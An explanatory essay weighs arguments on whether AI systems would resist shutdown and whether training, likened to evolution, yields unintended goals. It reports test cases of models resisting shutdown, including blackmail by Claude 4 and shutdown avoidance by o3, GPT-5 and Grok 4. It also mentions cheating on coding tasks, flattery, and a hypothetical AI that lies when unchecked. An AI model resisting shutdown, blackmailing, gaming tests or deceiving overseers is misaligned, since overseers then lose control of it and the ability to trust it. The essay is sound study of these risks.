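Decisions made in several stages produce a bias. Suppose Sia sees five prizes, one a day, and may take one or wait for the next. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, the favourite has a four in five chance of coming after the first day, so she will probably wait. She also tends to keep her present desires, since changing them may lead her future self to choose something she doesn't now want. In Gallow's simplest case of this kind, with all the outcomes drawn from the same distribution, she keeps her desires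 two times in three.

The first of these results seems to support Russell. If being switched off leads to one outcome and staying on leaves four open, the same arithmetic favours staying on. Gallow warns that a bias towards having more choices later is not a bias towards survival. He imagines a game in which Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with pulling the trigger, because the safe option leaves nothing more to decide. This is a good counterexample to the claim that such a bias always favours survival, but in a real shutdown, as in the example with the prizes, staying on usually leaves more choices open.

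Critics have mostly attacked the random draws. Real agents tend to value similar outcomes similarly, so the values assigned to those outcomes shouldn't be independent. Gallow has replied that anyone who objects should say which distribution to use instead. That is a fair challenge to Bostrom, who claimed to need no knowledge of an AI's goals. It matters less for systems that developers train to do particular jobs, because their desires, if they have any, are unlikely to be random. Gallow grants this too. An agent that wants to finish a long job has the reason Russell gave for staying switched on, regardless of what an agent with random desires would want.

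*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to do without a distribution. It argues from premises about an agent's persistence that the human power to override an agent is a disadvantage to it whatever its goal. It concedes that this gives only the direction of the incentive, not its size. In the coffee example, the robot always has some reason to press the button, but the reason is only as strong as q, and a small disadvantage can outweigh it.

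The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). An agent may have many goals, and staying on may serve one but conflict with another, such as respect for what people want, so we have to know what the goals are and how the agent weighs them. He adds that arguments about human extinction require agents that resist shutdown even when their own actions would lead to catastrophe, and a catastrophe would frustrate a great many goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) likewise concludes that the argument needs more substantial assumptions about what AI systems are like and what motivates them.

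Others doubt that agents would need to preserve their goals, the item on Bostrom's list that did best in Gallow's analysis. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that rationality about means doesn't require it. One reply is that developers will probably build agents that judge the future by their present values anyway, since people roughly do this and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AI that doesn't.

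Heylighen also rejects the thesis, because the real world contains too many possibilities for any machine to compute how well each would satisfy its goals. But people can't do that computation either, and they still charge their phones before a long journey. To have a reason to avoid being switched off, an agent needs only to see that it would then be unable to finish its task.

These objections refute the claim that almost any intelligent agent will seek survival and power, but not Russell's more limited point that an agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown without having evolved one. How often it acts on that reason depends on its other goals and on what it would lose by resisting.

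### Drives copied from human writing

A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, and natural selection shaped those people. Their novels, letters and arguments are full of ambition, greed and fear of death. When a character in a story finds out that someone plans to kill him, the text usually continues with pleading, flight or a fight, and a network that predicts it well must have learned that pattern. Developers then train the network to behave as a helpful assistant, but it may still be able to use the patterns it learned earlier.

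Heylighen accepts much of this. He says that language models implicitly absorb human values along with human knowledge, and he uses this to argue that they can learn to apply ethical values. He distinguishes these "acquired preferences" from the inherent values of living things, because a model has no body or metabolism to maintain them when no user is interacting with it.

The distinction is real, but it doesn't support his conclusion that we needn't worry about AI wanting to dominate people. If models can learn fairness from text, they can also learn ambition. And a learned preference that appears only in certain conversations can still do damage there if the model can send emails or run programs.

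But human writing also includes martyrs, loyal servants and people who accept death calmly. We can't predict which of these a model will resemble just because it copies human writing, so copying gives no reason to expect a strong or constant drive to survive. Still, the second premise of the reassuring argument is misleading for language models because, although they did not evolve, they learned from the words of animals that did.

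### How current models respond to shutdown

Some models have acted to avoid shutdown in tests. In a 2025 experiment that Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive study so far. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and continued to further problems between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority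 over everything else reduced its rate to 2%.

Thorstad doesn't find the initial rates of 88% to 95% surprising, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He allows that it may be more surprising that telling a model to accept shutdown didn't always eliminate the resistance. He cites a follow-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, in which three leading models completely stopped resisting once the researchers explained how the models should shut themselves down. The resistance also vanished when the researchers told the models that they were being shut down to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

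That last result is hard to reconcile with a fear of death, because a frightened agent should resist more when told it will be permanently deleted. It suggests that the models had misjudged which instruction mattered most. But if they were only trying to finish the task, that is not entirely reassuring, because so was Russell's robot. Grok 4's 72% shows that a model can keep avoiding shutdown after a user has asked it not to. The results don't show whether it worked out that it had to stay on or simply continued the kind of work it was trained to do.

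The blackmail case is more open to the alternative interpretation that the model was playing a role. An affair, a deadline and a threatened machine make a familiar plot, and a model that had learned from fiction might continue it in the expected way. If so, we can infer little from the behaviour about what the model would do in a less dramatic setting. The behaviour would still matter in practice, because a real supervisor would receive the same threat whether the model was afraid or acting.

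Thorstad adds that the maths study covered one kind of task, in which resistance harmed nobody, and that most of the resistance came from a single model. He accepts that some systems resist shutdown in some situations and that future ones probably will without substantial intervention, but he denies that this is good evidence that they would resist when a catastrophe was at stake.

LeCun's remark that the robot has no reason to stay on after delivering the coffee suggests a way to tell some of these explanations apart. If a model had finished all its work and had no later task to protect, but still resisted shutdown, the need to complete a task could not explain its resistance. Researchers would then have to find out whether it was playing a role, for instance by testing whether it still resisted when nothing in the situation resembled a story.

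## The argument from human evolution to unintended AI goals

Pinker and LeCun expect machines to lack our drives because machines did not evolve. Yudkowsky and several other AI researchers instead compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, but it produced people who care about many things and rarely about spreading their genes. In the same way, they argue, developers who train an AI to be helpful may get a system with different goals.

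### How the argument developed

Yudkowsky set out the part of the argument about human evolution in a group of essays from November 2007, which discussed the idea that animals execute adaptations rather than pursue fitness. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, on the site Read the Sequences, he asks why brains that evolved for reproduction invented condoms.

Yudkowsky thinks a person could in principle want only to spread their genes. Such a person would eat because starving people leave no children, and would give up sweets on learning that sweets did more harm than good. But animals had rewards long before any of them could plan. Eating, mating and scaring off rivals felt good because they had been correlated with reproduction. When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get more of what already felt good. That was a much smaller change than rebuilding the whole mind around one aim,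 which selection can't do all at once. Humans therefore ended up with what he calls "a thousand shards of desire" instead of the single aim of spreading their genes.

Yudkowsky was glad of this because he prefers people who love music and learning to people obsessed with their genes. The essay contrasts natural selection with a human engineer, who after inventing a mind that plans would have thrown out the old rewards and written in the goal. It doesn't discuss how to train an AI. Applying it to AI requires the further claim that developers who train a neural network are in the position of natural selection rather than that engineer, because they can adjust the weights according to results but don't know how to write a goal into them. This claim describes current training fairly, but it is about engineering, and facts about humans can't establish it.

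Evan Hubinger and his co-authors supplied a vocabulary for discussing machines in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call training an optimiser because it searches for network weights that score well. The trained network may not be an optimiser itself. One that sorts pictures, for example, usually doesn't search for anything. If a network does search, for example among plans, they call it a mesa-optimiser and the training process the base optimiser. Inner alignment is their name for the problem of what the network's own objective will be and how to make it the right one. In these terms, natural selection is a base optimiser and a human mind is a mesa-optimiser. The paper concludes only that the two objectives can differ in the human case.

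In 2022, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, argued that apes ate because they were hungry and could not have reasoned about their genes. Humans can, but once they gained that ability they kept following the old desires, with much greater skill, instead of choosing meals and partners to spread their genes. Soares expects something similar of AI, whose abilities would carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour.

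The best-known version is in the fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its main examples are sweeteners and contraception. A taste for sweetness led our ancestors to energy-rich food, as Williams said of fruit and candy, but people now satisfy it with sucralose, which is far sweeter than sugar and supplies almost no energy. Sexual desire used to lead to children, but contraception lets people satisfy it without having any.

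Sucralose shows that the desire was for a taste rather than for energy, but someone who drinks diet cola in a country with plenty of food isn't obviously leaving fewer descendants. Contraception is the better example of behavior that reduces reproductive success. Where nearly every child survives, a couple who could have raised four children but had two will usually have fewer grandchildren.

Biologists call such cases evolutionary mismatch. *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (Lloyd, Rao and colleagues, 2024) compares a trait in two environments and gives practical questions for testing whether a mismatch is real. By that standard, a claim about sweeteners needs evidence about both ancestral and modern diets. The claim about contraception needs less evidence, because nobody doubts that sex produced more children before reliable contraception.

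### The argument in steps

The different versions share a common core:

1. Natural selection favoured human traits according to how well they spread the genes behind them.
2. It produced minds that can understand this standard and could try to meet it.
3. Those minds don't try to meet it. They want things such as food, sex, status and children, which went along with the spread of genes in ancestral conditions.
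4. Given new technology, they satisfy these wants in ways that do little to spread their genes, or even prevent it.
5. Training an AI resembles natural selection in the respects that led to this result.
6. So an AI that developers train to meet some standard may not want to meet it.

Step 6 is a weak conclusion because it is only about what may happen. One clear case is enough to show that selecting for a result need not produce a mind that wants it, and many critics of the argument accept this much. The philosopher Will MacAskill, for instance, thinks the comparison with evolution is fine for making this point to a layperson but a bad guide to how hard it will be to give AI systems the right goals.

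Yudkowsky and Soares go much further. They write that the preferences of a mature AI will be "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". The words come from a passage that Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, quote in order to attack it. This strong conclusion needs at least two more premises:

7. What happened to humans is typical of such processes, and not one outcome among many.
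8. Once an AI is powerful, a difference between what it wants and what we trained it for will lead to results that are bad by the standard of its training.

If we can't predict an AI's goals, we can't conclude from that alone that they will be bad. To conclude that, one must also believe, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that most of the goals it might have would be bad for us.

### How a small difference could matter

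Soares accepted in 2022 that the strong conclusion was a separate claim. He hoped everyone would agree that people regularly give up genetic success for other things, but he thought there was more room for argument about whether a future would be any good if an AI cared about goodness only in the way we care about our genes. He thought it wouldn't be, because the best way to satisfy a desire is often extreme, and similar ideas lead to different actions in extreme cases. Loving your children and wanting to spread your genes led to much the same behaviour on the savannah, but they would lead to different behaviour if you could make your children healthier by removing their genes.

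The book illustrates this with Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to keep users engaged. Scott Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten describes four versions. In the simplest, a superintelligent Mink cages people and makes them chat with delight all day. In the next, it prefers artificial chat partners and kills the real ones. In the third, it finds that strings of nonsense trigger its sense of engagement better than conversation does, much as opioids act on people. In the last, it prefers angry partners, for no reason anyone could have foreseen. Yudkowsky and Soares expect many such complications at once.

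Mink illustrates premise 8, but a story can't show that the premise is true. The harm done by a difference in aims depends partly on how an AI values having more of each thing. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources to divide between human welfare and a project of its own, and gives welfare a weight of 10% and the project 90%. If value rises in proportion to the resources spent, the AI always gains more value by spending a unit on the project, so it spends all 100 there and nothing on people. If instead each doubling of the resources spent on a goal adds a fixed amount of value, the AI does best by spending 10 units on people and 90 on its project. If resources grow a thousandfold, the first AI still spends nothing on people, while the second spends 10,000 units.

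Premise 8 fits the first AI much better than the second, but the human case gives no clear reason to expect an AI like the first, since people who love both music and their children seldom give up either completely for the other.

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the example of the second AI in *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect that an AI that cared a little about kindness would eventually invent something that is to kindness what birth control is to reproduction. It would then spend its 10 units on "a pointless shadow of what any human would wish or intend". The worry is reasonable, because a share of the resources is no use to people if the AI's idea of their welfare is badly wrong. But it assumes that the AI's idea would be wrong in a way that matters, which is what the argument was meant to show.

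One defence of the book is that its conclusion was never meant to rest on evolution alone. On this reading, chapter 4 uses evolution and examples from AI to show that the relation between training and preferences is complicated. It then adds that some complications will be hard to notice or remove, and that others will appear only after an AI has thought about its own goals or built further AIs. The strong conclusion depends on all of these claims. This reading is fairer to the chapter than one that draws the whole conclusion from the example of condoms, but the added claims need evidence of their own.

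Barnett and his co-authors count more than 1,400 words of stories about Mink and its makers in the chapter, and effectively no empirical research on whether current methods give AI systems alien motives. A supplement to the book lists real incidents, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users. Barnett and his co-authors reply that these behaviours are all rare and distinctly human.

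They are right that blackmail is poor evidence of an alien mind. But no developer meant to train a model that blackmails people, so the incidents support the weak conclusion whether the models had human motives, alien motives or none.

### Whether evolution has a goal

Many critics object that humans can't have missed evolution's goal because evolution has none. Selection has no mind, so it has no intention for a couple to thwart by using a condom.

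The objection that evolution doesn't want anything is correct, but the argument doesn't require it to. The first premise refers only to a standard by which some traits spread and others don't. Gradient descent doesn't want anything either, and it still shapes what a network does. Soares adds that the objection should not comfort anyone, because a future AI might say that its makers' wishes were too muddled to count as a goal, and that it wouldn't have cared about them anyway.

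Unlike evolution, developers have intentions when they train an AI. Evolution can therefore illustrate how motives can differ from what was rewarded, but not how developers can reward the wrong thing.

Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer on AI risk, raised a more serious objection in 2023. He argued that fitness measures how strongly selection acts and is not its target. His example was bacteria that can produce a toxin and its antidote. Making both uses energy but gives a strain an advantage when neighbouring bacteria are vulnerable. Once every neighbour has the antidote, a strain that makes neither can grow faster. Selection therefore favours producing the toxin at one time and not at another, so it has no fixed target that the bacteria could adopt as a goal.

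Sotala compared this with AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The tactics that succeed change as its opponents improve, but training always rewards the program for winning. A defender of the argument answered that surviving and reproducing is as constant a goal as winning, since only the methods change. Sotala replied that AlphaGo's training pushed it towards one kind of end state from the start, while evolution gave humans many motives, some close to reproduction, such as wanting children, and others far from it, such as wanting to make art.

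In Sober's terms, there was selection for attachment to children, but "fitness" is the name for reproductive success, not another trait that selection favoured. Premise 1 is still correct, because it says only how selection favours traits. But there is no reason to think that minds that wanted to spread their genes were ever among the variants under selection. Their absence is therefore weak evidence that selecting for a result tends to produce minds that want something else.

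Sotala accepts a weak version of the argument, that a mind's behaviour may change by some unknown amount in new conditions. He rejects the stronger version, that history shows an AI's behaviour will change catastrophically by default.

The same defender pointed out that abstract desires can lead to very new behaviour. For almost all of human history nobody tried to eradicate a disease, because nobody knew how. Then people eradicated smallpox out of curiosity, altruism and fear of death, which are old motives. An observer who saw only their behaviour might have concluded that a new drive had appeared.

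Sotala agreed that the behaviour was new, but he thought that people from the distant past would have understood it. If they heard that sorcerers had destroyed a disease for ever, they might cheer, particularly if it had killed someone they loved. He said that if an AI carried its trained motives into new situations in that way, we would generally be pleased with the result. The smallpox case shows that old motives can produce actions nobody could have predicted, but it gives no reason to expect those actions to be bad by the standards of people who knew the motives.

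### Whether humans have failed by evolution's standard

The AI researcher Katja Grace and others have questioned the third and fourth premises. People still want food, safety and children, and most of them act on those wants. Modern cities are very different from the savannah, yet their inhabitants mostly avoid starvation, look for partners and care for their children, so any failure to carry motives into new conditions is mild.

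Yudkowsky and Soares reply that wanting children is very different from wanting to spread one's genes. Sperm banks have to pay their donors, though a man who wanted to spread his genes would pay to donate. People compete much harder for promotions and places at famous universities than for the chance to donate sperm. Most tyrants in history could have fathered thousands of children but didn't try.

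In his 2022 version, Soares asks whether you would agree to die now and be replaced by something that would use your atoms to spread your genes as widely as possible. Someone who wanted only genetic success could hardly imagine a better offer. Almost nobody would accept it, which shows that people don't care about their genes above all else.

The supplement also imagines a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery. The child keeps the same personality, never falls ill and lives much longer. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that many parents would be thrilled, and infer that parents care about children and not about genes. But Williams defined a gene as hereditary information, so replacing the DNA doesn't necessarily destroy the genes. If the new machinery carried the parents' traits and passed them on to grandchildren, much of what selection favours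 would survive. To support the inference, the treatment would also have to erase this inheritance, and it is less obvious that parents would welcome that.

They also claim that humanity has accepted every technology that offered more of what people like, such as tasty food or sex without reproduction. That is roughly true, but it leaves out technologies that help people have children. Couples go through expensive and unpleasant fertility treatment to have a baby, and many want one who is genetically theirs.

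Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI, has argued that humans are an outstanding success for evolution. Perhaps a few million people lived before farming began, and the United Nations estimated in 2024 that there were about 8.2 billion. No large wild animal is nearly as numerous. Cannell measures success by how well the species as a whole does, and says that a real failure of alignment would have led to extinction. The rise of human minds could have wiped out human genes, but it did not.

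Cannell's opponents reply that selection works on relative success. If everyone has twice as many surviving children, the population grows but no gene becomes more common compared with its alternatives. They are right about the biology, so Cannell's measure is not inclusive fitness, but it may still be the right one for someone whose main fear is human extinction.

Others object that no particular population size can count as enough. If 8 billion people satisfy evolution's standard, it is unclear why a million would not have, since a million is already more than a thousand.

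In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight describes the usual reading, that evolution tried to make us maximise reproduction and failed, as shown by falling birth rates everywhere. The United Nations put the world average at about 2.25 children per woman in 2024, down from around five in the 1960s. A population needs roughly 2.1 to replace itself, and the UN expected the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Our ancestors' success can be divided into staying alive and having children. People in rich countries are now better at staying alive than any of their ancestors were, but many have too few children to replace themselves.

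It is hard to say how long this will last. People who want children whatever their circumstances will leave more descendants than people who only want sex, so if the difference is partly heritable, the desire for children should become more common. That would take many generations, and conditions may change again first.

The verdict on humans depends on which standard one applies:

| Standard | How people do today |
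|---|---|
| Spreading one's own genes as far as possible | Very badly, since hardly anyone tries |
| Wanting what ancestors wanted, such as food, safety, sex and children | Mostly well, with some substitutes such as sucralose |
| Numbers of the species | Extremely well so far, with falling birth rates |

The weak conclusion requires only that people fail by the first standard, and they do. The strong conclusion is about how badly things turn out, so the other two standards are more relevant, and by those the human record is mixed at worst. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that record to get much worse as technology improves, and they may be right. But this is a forecast about humans, and it supports a forecast about AI less firmly than past events would.

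Even if humans have succeeded as a species by evolution's standard, that might not reassure us about AI. Someone asked Cannell to suppose that a single superintelligent AI took over, and that it cared about human welfare as much as a randomly chosen person cares about maximising the number of their descendants. He agreed that this would not be a success. He compared it to one medieval person gaining control of the world by magic, and put the chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well by evolution's standard at between 50% and 90%, which leaves at least a 10% chance that it would not.

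Cannell's optimism depends on there being many AIs. He argues that if each cares about people at least slightly and their other aims conflict, the shared concern for people will dominate in the long run. The argument works only if the AIs' mistakes are independent, like the two motives for helping in Sober and Wilson's example of a parent. AI systems trained by similar methods on similar text could easily make the same mistake.

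### What the human case adds

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, has asked whether the fact that humans care about things besides their genes gives us any additional reason to worry about AI.

A general argument that training can produce unintended goals doesn't depend on evolution. Training affects how a system behaves in the situations that come up during training, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour in those situations. For example, developers who train a system to answer truthfully on questions whose answers they know might get a truthful system, or one that tells the truth when they can check and lies when they can't. Nothing in the training distinguishes the two, so which one they get depends on what kinds of solution the learning method tends to find.

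Garfinkel finds the abstract argument that training may not produce the intended goal sensible, but he doesn't think the human case is further evidence of danger. He even suggests that it would be more worrying if humans had turned out to care only about their genes. He doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that such people would be more extreme than humans with many ordinary desires, because they would sacrifice anything else for a single abstract aim, even in conditions their ancestors never met.

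A researcher who replied to Garfinkel largely agreed, but saw one use for the example. Some people may assume that the simplest goal that fits the training will be the one the developers intended. Humans are a counterexample, because "spread your genes" briefly describes what selection favoured but isn't what people want.

Garfinkel would prefer to consider more of evolution's effects on human motives, and he uses violence as an example. Ancestors who killed at random were often killed or driven out by others, but killing sometimes benefited them. On high estimates, our ancestors may have killed an average of about 0.25 people each. Most people today find it very hard to kill anyone and will give up a lot to avoid it, even in places their ancestors could not have imagined.

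This aversion to killing is imperfect. Strong enough incentives overcome it, and a small minority of people hardly feel it. It also weakens as the method becomes less like the ones our ancestors had, so people find it easier to kill with a drone than with a rock. Garfinkel concludes that evolution deserves perhaps a B minus as evidence about whether we could train AI systems not to murder by rewarding peaceful behaviour.

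The other researcher thought even this was too generous, unless we expect AI systems to face situations like those our ancestors faced. But the example does show that anyone who cites only contraception has chosen the case that suits the strong conclusion. Selection produced the sexual desire that condoms separate from reproduction, but it also produced the aversion to killing, which mostly survives in cities. Neither case shows how often AI training goes wrong.

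Garfinkel's correspondent suggested asking these questions about language models instead. We know far more about the text a model learned from than about our ancestors' lives. Researchers can also train a model further under conditions they choose and see what it does when those conditions change.

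## How training an AI differs from evolving a species

The argument from human evolution assumes that training an AI resembles natural selection in the ways that led humans not to care about their genes. Everyone in the debate accepts that the two processes differ, but they disagree about whether the differences matter and whether the way a child learns would be a better guide to what training will produce.

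| | Natural selection | Learning in one human life | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | A genome, which builds a brain that then learns | Connections in the brain | The network's weights |
| How often | Once a generation | Continually | Up to millions of times in a run |
| Feedback | Number of surviving offspring | Surprises, pleasures and pains all day long | The next word of a text, or a score for an attempt |
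| What happens to learned content | It dies with the animal, unless culture passes it on | It stays, apart from what the person forgets | It stays in the weights, which engineers can copy exactly |
| Who checks the result | Nobody | Parents, teachers and the learner | Developers, who can test the model and retrain it |

The human genome has about three billion letters, far too few to specify each of the brain's roughly hundred trillion connections. It contains instructions for growing a brain, along with some built-in rewards such as the pleasure of sweetness, and learning then shapes much of the wiring. A mutation can change what a person wants only indirectly, by changing how the brain grows or what it finds rewarding, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts the connections in an AI's neural network.

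At 20 to 30 years per generation, selection has had 10,000 to 15,000 generations in which to adjust our ancestors' genomes over the last 300,000 years. A large training run can update a model's weights that many times in a few days.

Each life also provides natural selection with very little information. A deer that dies young leaves no offspring, and that count doesn't show whether the cause was slow legs, weak eyes or bad luck. A network learning to predict text gets a correction at every word. In information theory, an event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a word the network gave a probability of 0.1 carries about 3.3 bits, and a thousand such words carry about 3,300.

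Reinforcement learning is closer to evolution in how little information its feedback can carry: a mark of pass or fail carries at most one bit, even if the attempt ran to 10,000 words. But the gradient gives the direction to move each weight to make that attempt more or less likely, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they help. Developers can also score each step of the work, not only the result.

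### Learning in one lifetime as the better comparison

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks the way to predict what an AI will value is to look at how a single person develops values. He argued this in 2022 and again in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023).

Pope's main reason is that evolution acted on our values indirectly. It shaped the genome, which set up how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding, and each person's values then came out of that learning. Pope thinks that if we already knew how someone's brain learns, what it finds rewarding and what has happened to them, we would learn nothing more about their values from knowing what evolution favoured. Training acts directly on the network, much as a lifetime of learning acts on a brain.

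Pope also thinks we have better evidence about human learning than about human evolution. Billions of people have learned, each with a somewhat different brain and upbringing, but the human species evolved only once. Researchers can watch children learn today, but they have to guess at many of the conditions our ancestors lived in. Pope once weighted the evidence about how training shapes an AI's goals at roughly 60% for human learning, 4% for human evolution and 36% for everything else. He had not considered the figures very deeply, and he later shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning.

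Human learning doesn't show that people want whatever rewards them. Pope imagines a button that would stimulate your brain's reward system as strongly as possible but also kill a member of your family. Most people would refuse to press it, because they have come to care about their family rather than the reward. Yet their values have a lot in common with what they found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs is unlikely to want a world without dogs, even if they gain enormous power. So human learning supports the weak conclusion that training may produce unintended goals, but is evidence against the claim that those goals will be alien.

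Although there are billions of people, they share nearly all their genes and so have much the same built-in rewards, including whatever makes most children care about other people's approval and distress. AI developers have to supply their own rewards. Children usually grow up to be decent, which is good evidence about learning with human rewards but weaker evidence about learning with different ones.

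Pope also rejects the usual account of sweets and contraception, in which evolution trained people on the savannah and then released them into the modern world. People who eat ice cream today never lived on the savannah; they grew up with ice cream, and their brains learned to like it. In his terms, ancient and modern humans are separate training runs of similar learners in different surroundings, rather than a single trained model that behaves differently when its inputs change.

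This is a good point about acquired tastes. But newborn babies already prefer sweet liquids, and selection produced that preference before confectionery existed. The inherited part of human motivation does fit the usual description.

### Which part of AI development corresponds to evolution

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who draws heavily on neuroscience, had already criticised the comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can learn to do almost any mental task a person can. Byrnes takes the analogy to consist of three claims about how people will create it:

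- An automated outer process, such as gradient descent, searches for an inner program.
- The outer process does the real design work, so engineers have little idea how the inner program operates.
- The inner program is intelligent by itself, just as a person can answer a question without waiting for descendants to evolve.

He expects that two of these may hold, but not all three. He prefers to compare the genome to the code that engineers write for training a model, a lifetime of learning to the training, and an adult to the trained model. The engineers take evolution's place. They may use an automated search to choose a few settings, such as the number of layers in the network, but they design the learning method deliberately.

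Byrnes argues that automated search is a good way to find programs that are very complicated but need little computation to run. A program that recognises trucks has to handle countless shapes and colours, but a computer can test it thousands of times a second. Learning methods, by contrast, rest on fairly simple principles, but a single run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, so testing millions of them would take far too much computing time. He adds that engineers built flying machines by studying wings and aerodynamics, without imitating natural selection.

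Engineers still design the main learning methods. But a trained language model can also learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, with no change to its weights, and this ability came from gradient descent without anyone programming it. Byrnes acknowledged in 2021 that GPT-3 did something like this, though he doubted that it was the right sort of learning for AGI. As models rely more on what they work out between the question and the answer, his second claim describes them better than it did then.

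Replacing evolution with engineers doesn't guarantee that the engineers will get what they want. Byrnes illustrates this in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), a review of the dispute, with a story about a demigod called Ev. She designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to be good at spreading their genes. She gives them pain so that they avoid injury, a liking for sugar so that they eat well, and curiosity so that they explore. She tests them in Africa, adjusts the design until it works, and then leaves.

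When Ev returns in 2025, she finds people sitting indoors, exploring imaginary worlds in video games. Some take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, and others care intensely about the position of Jupiter. This behavior surprises her, although she chose every drive for a sensible reason. Byrnes expects that AI developers could be similarly surprised, especially if their systems can invent new technology.

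The story is a reply to people who think evolution failed only because it had no foresight. But Ev left her creations alone for 100,000 years, a disadvantage that developers can avoid. Byrnes agrees that close supervision would make a big difference, if people can keep it up.

### Whether the differences affect the moral

Zack Davis's *The Standard Analogy* (2024) is a dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. Doomimir accepts that gradient descent and natural selection differ, but says, "I don't think the differences are relevant to the morals I draw." He uses evolution as a counterexample to the assumption that a process rewarding some result will produce a mind that wants that result.

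Simplicia agrees that the assumption is foolish but says she does not need it. She thinks developers can learn to predict which goals a given kind of training produces and choose their methods accordingly. Evolution favoured the spread of genes by whatever means worked, so the drives that spread them depended on many accidents of ancestral life. Developers, by contrast, can supply feedback on billions of examples of the behaviour they want. She mentions a network that learned clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round after reaching a limit. Researchers examined its workings and confirmed that it had learned a genuine method of addition.

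Doomimir replies that a result about sums doesn't show how an AI trained to be pleasant will behave in new conditions. He says early humans would have looked as if they were good at spreading their genes. Simplicia thinks aliens who watched them carefully could have predicted that their descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun.

Yudkowsky and Soares, whose views Doomimir's resemble, have made the same defence. In a 2022 passage that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky says he would expect the pattern from outer processes "on the order of both 'natural selection' and 'gradient descent'". Soares is more cautious. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he acknowledges that humans have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can foresee the difficulties and adjust their training, but he doesn't find the current proposals hopeful.

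The defence supports the weak conclusion but not the claim that an AI's goals are almost certain to be bad, because how often training goes wrong depends on how well people can steer it. Doomimir tries to support the stronger claim by assuming that a survivable future requires getting 100 bits of an AI's goals right. A random guess would then succeed about once in 10³⁰ tries, and he thinks current methods improve the odds by only a few bits. But he has no evidence for the figure of 100. Simplicia suspects that the range of acceptable goals is wider and that coming close would preserve much of the value. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing is also far from a random guess.

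### The sharp left turn

Soares wrote his 2022 essay mainly to describe an event he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that some team will eventually build an AI whose abilities carry over far beyond its training, into fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that at the same moment its good behaviour will prove shallow and won't carry over. His precedent is humans, who reached the moon without many generations of selection for rocket engineers, and whose new powers didn't make them care about their genes.

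He thinks abilities carry over further because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. Yudkowsky says that reality "hits back" against false beliefs. An AI that misunderstands how bridges work will make wrong predictions about them whatever its goals, which creates constant pressure to correct the mistake. An AI with bad goals faces no similar pressure to adopt good ones, because it can understand the world perfectly and use that understanding for any purpose.

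Soares imagines a developer called OpenMind, which trains an AI in games and simulations. The AI follows instructions in English, lets designated characters remove it from a game and answers moral questions well, so OpenMind concludes that the problem was easy. Then the AI's abilities expand. What it learned about not fooling itself still works, but it is no longer willing to be shut down, because staying on helps it achieve whatever goals it has. Thorstad's objection to instrumental convergence applies here too.

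The sharp left turn doesn't require an AI that redesigns itself. Soares points out that humans surpassed the other animals without being able to rebuild their own brains.

He says he is summarising his position more than arguing for it. He also expects AI systems to score better and better on tests of good behaviour until the sharp left turn, so good scores would not reassure him. That makes the prediction hard to test in advance. He names some things that might change his mind, including a real understanding of how intelligence works, or AI systems that pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. But he can't specify the thresholds beforehand.

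### Pope's explanation of the human jump

Pope replies that the human jump had a particular cause, which is missing from AI training. His explanation goes in steps:

1. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but when a generation dies, what it learned dies too. Only genes pass to the next generation, and selection changes them slowly.
2. Humans developed culture, which lets each generation hand on part of what it learned.
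3. Learning is so much faster than genetic change that even a small part was enough to transform the rate of progress.
4. Brains themselves had been improving smoothly. The jump came when their learning could accumulate, with no sudden leap in how well they learned.
5. AI developers don't throw away nearly everything their systems learn after each update, so they have no comparable reserve of wasted learning to release.

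He supports the third step with arithmetic. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person makes about 1.26 billion updates for each step of evolution. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, culture still moves about 126,000 times as fast as evolution, which he rounds to 100,000.

This comparison counts one update in a brain as equal to one generation of selection. Pope thinks the brain's update is probably worth more, but nobody has measured either. Even if it were worth only a thousandth as much, culture would still be about 126 times as fast, so the explanation is much more secure than the number.

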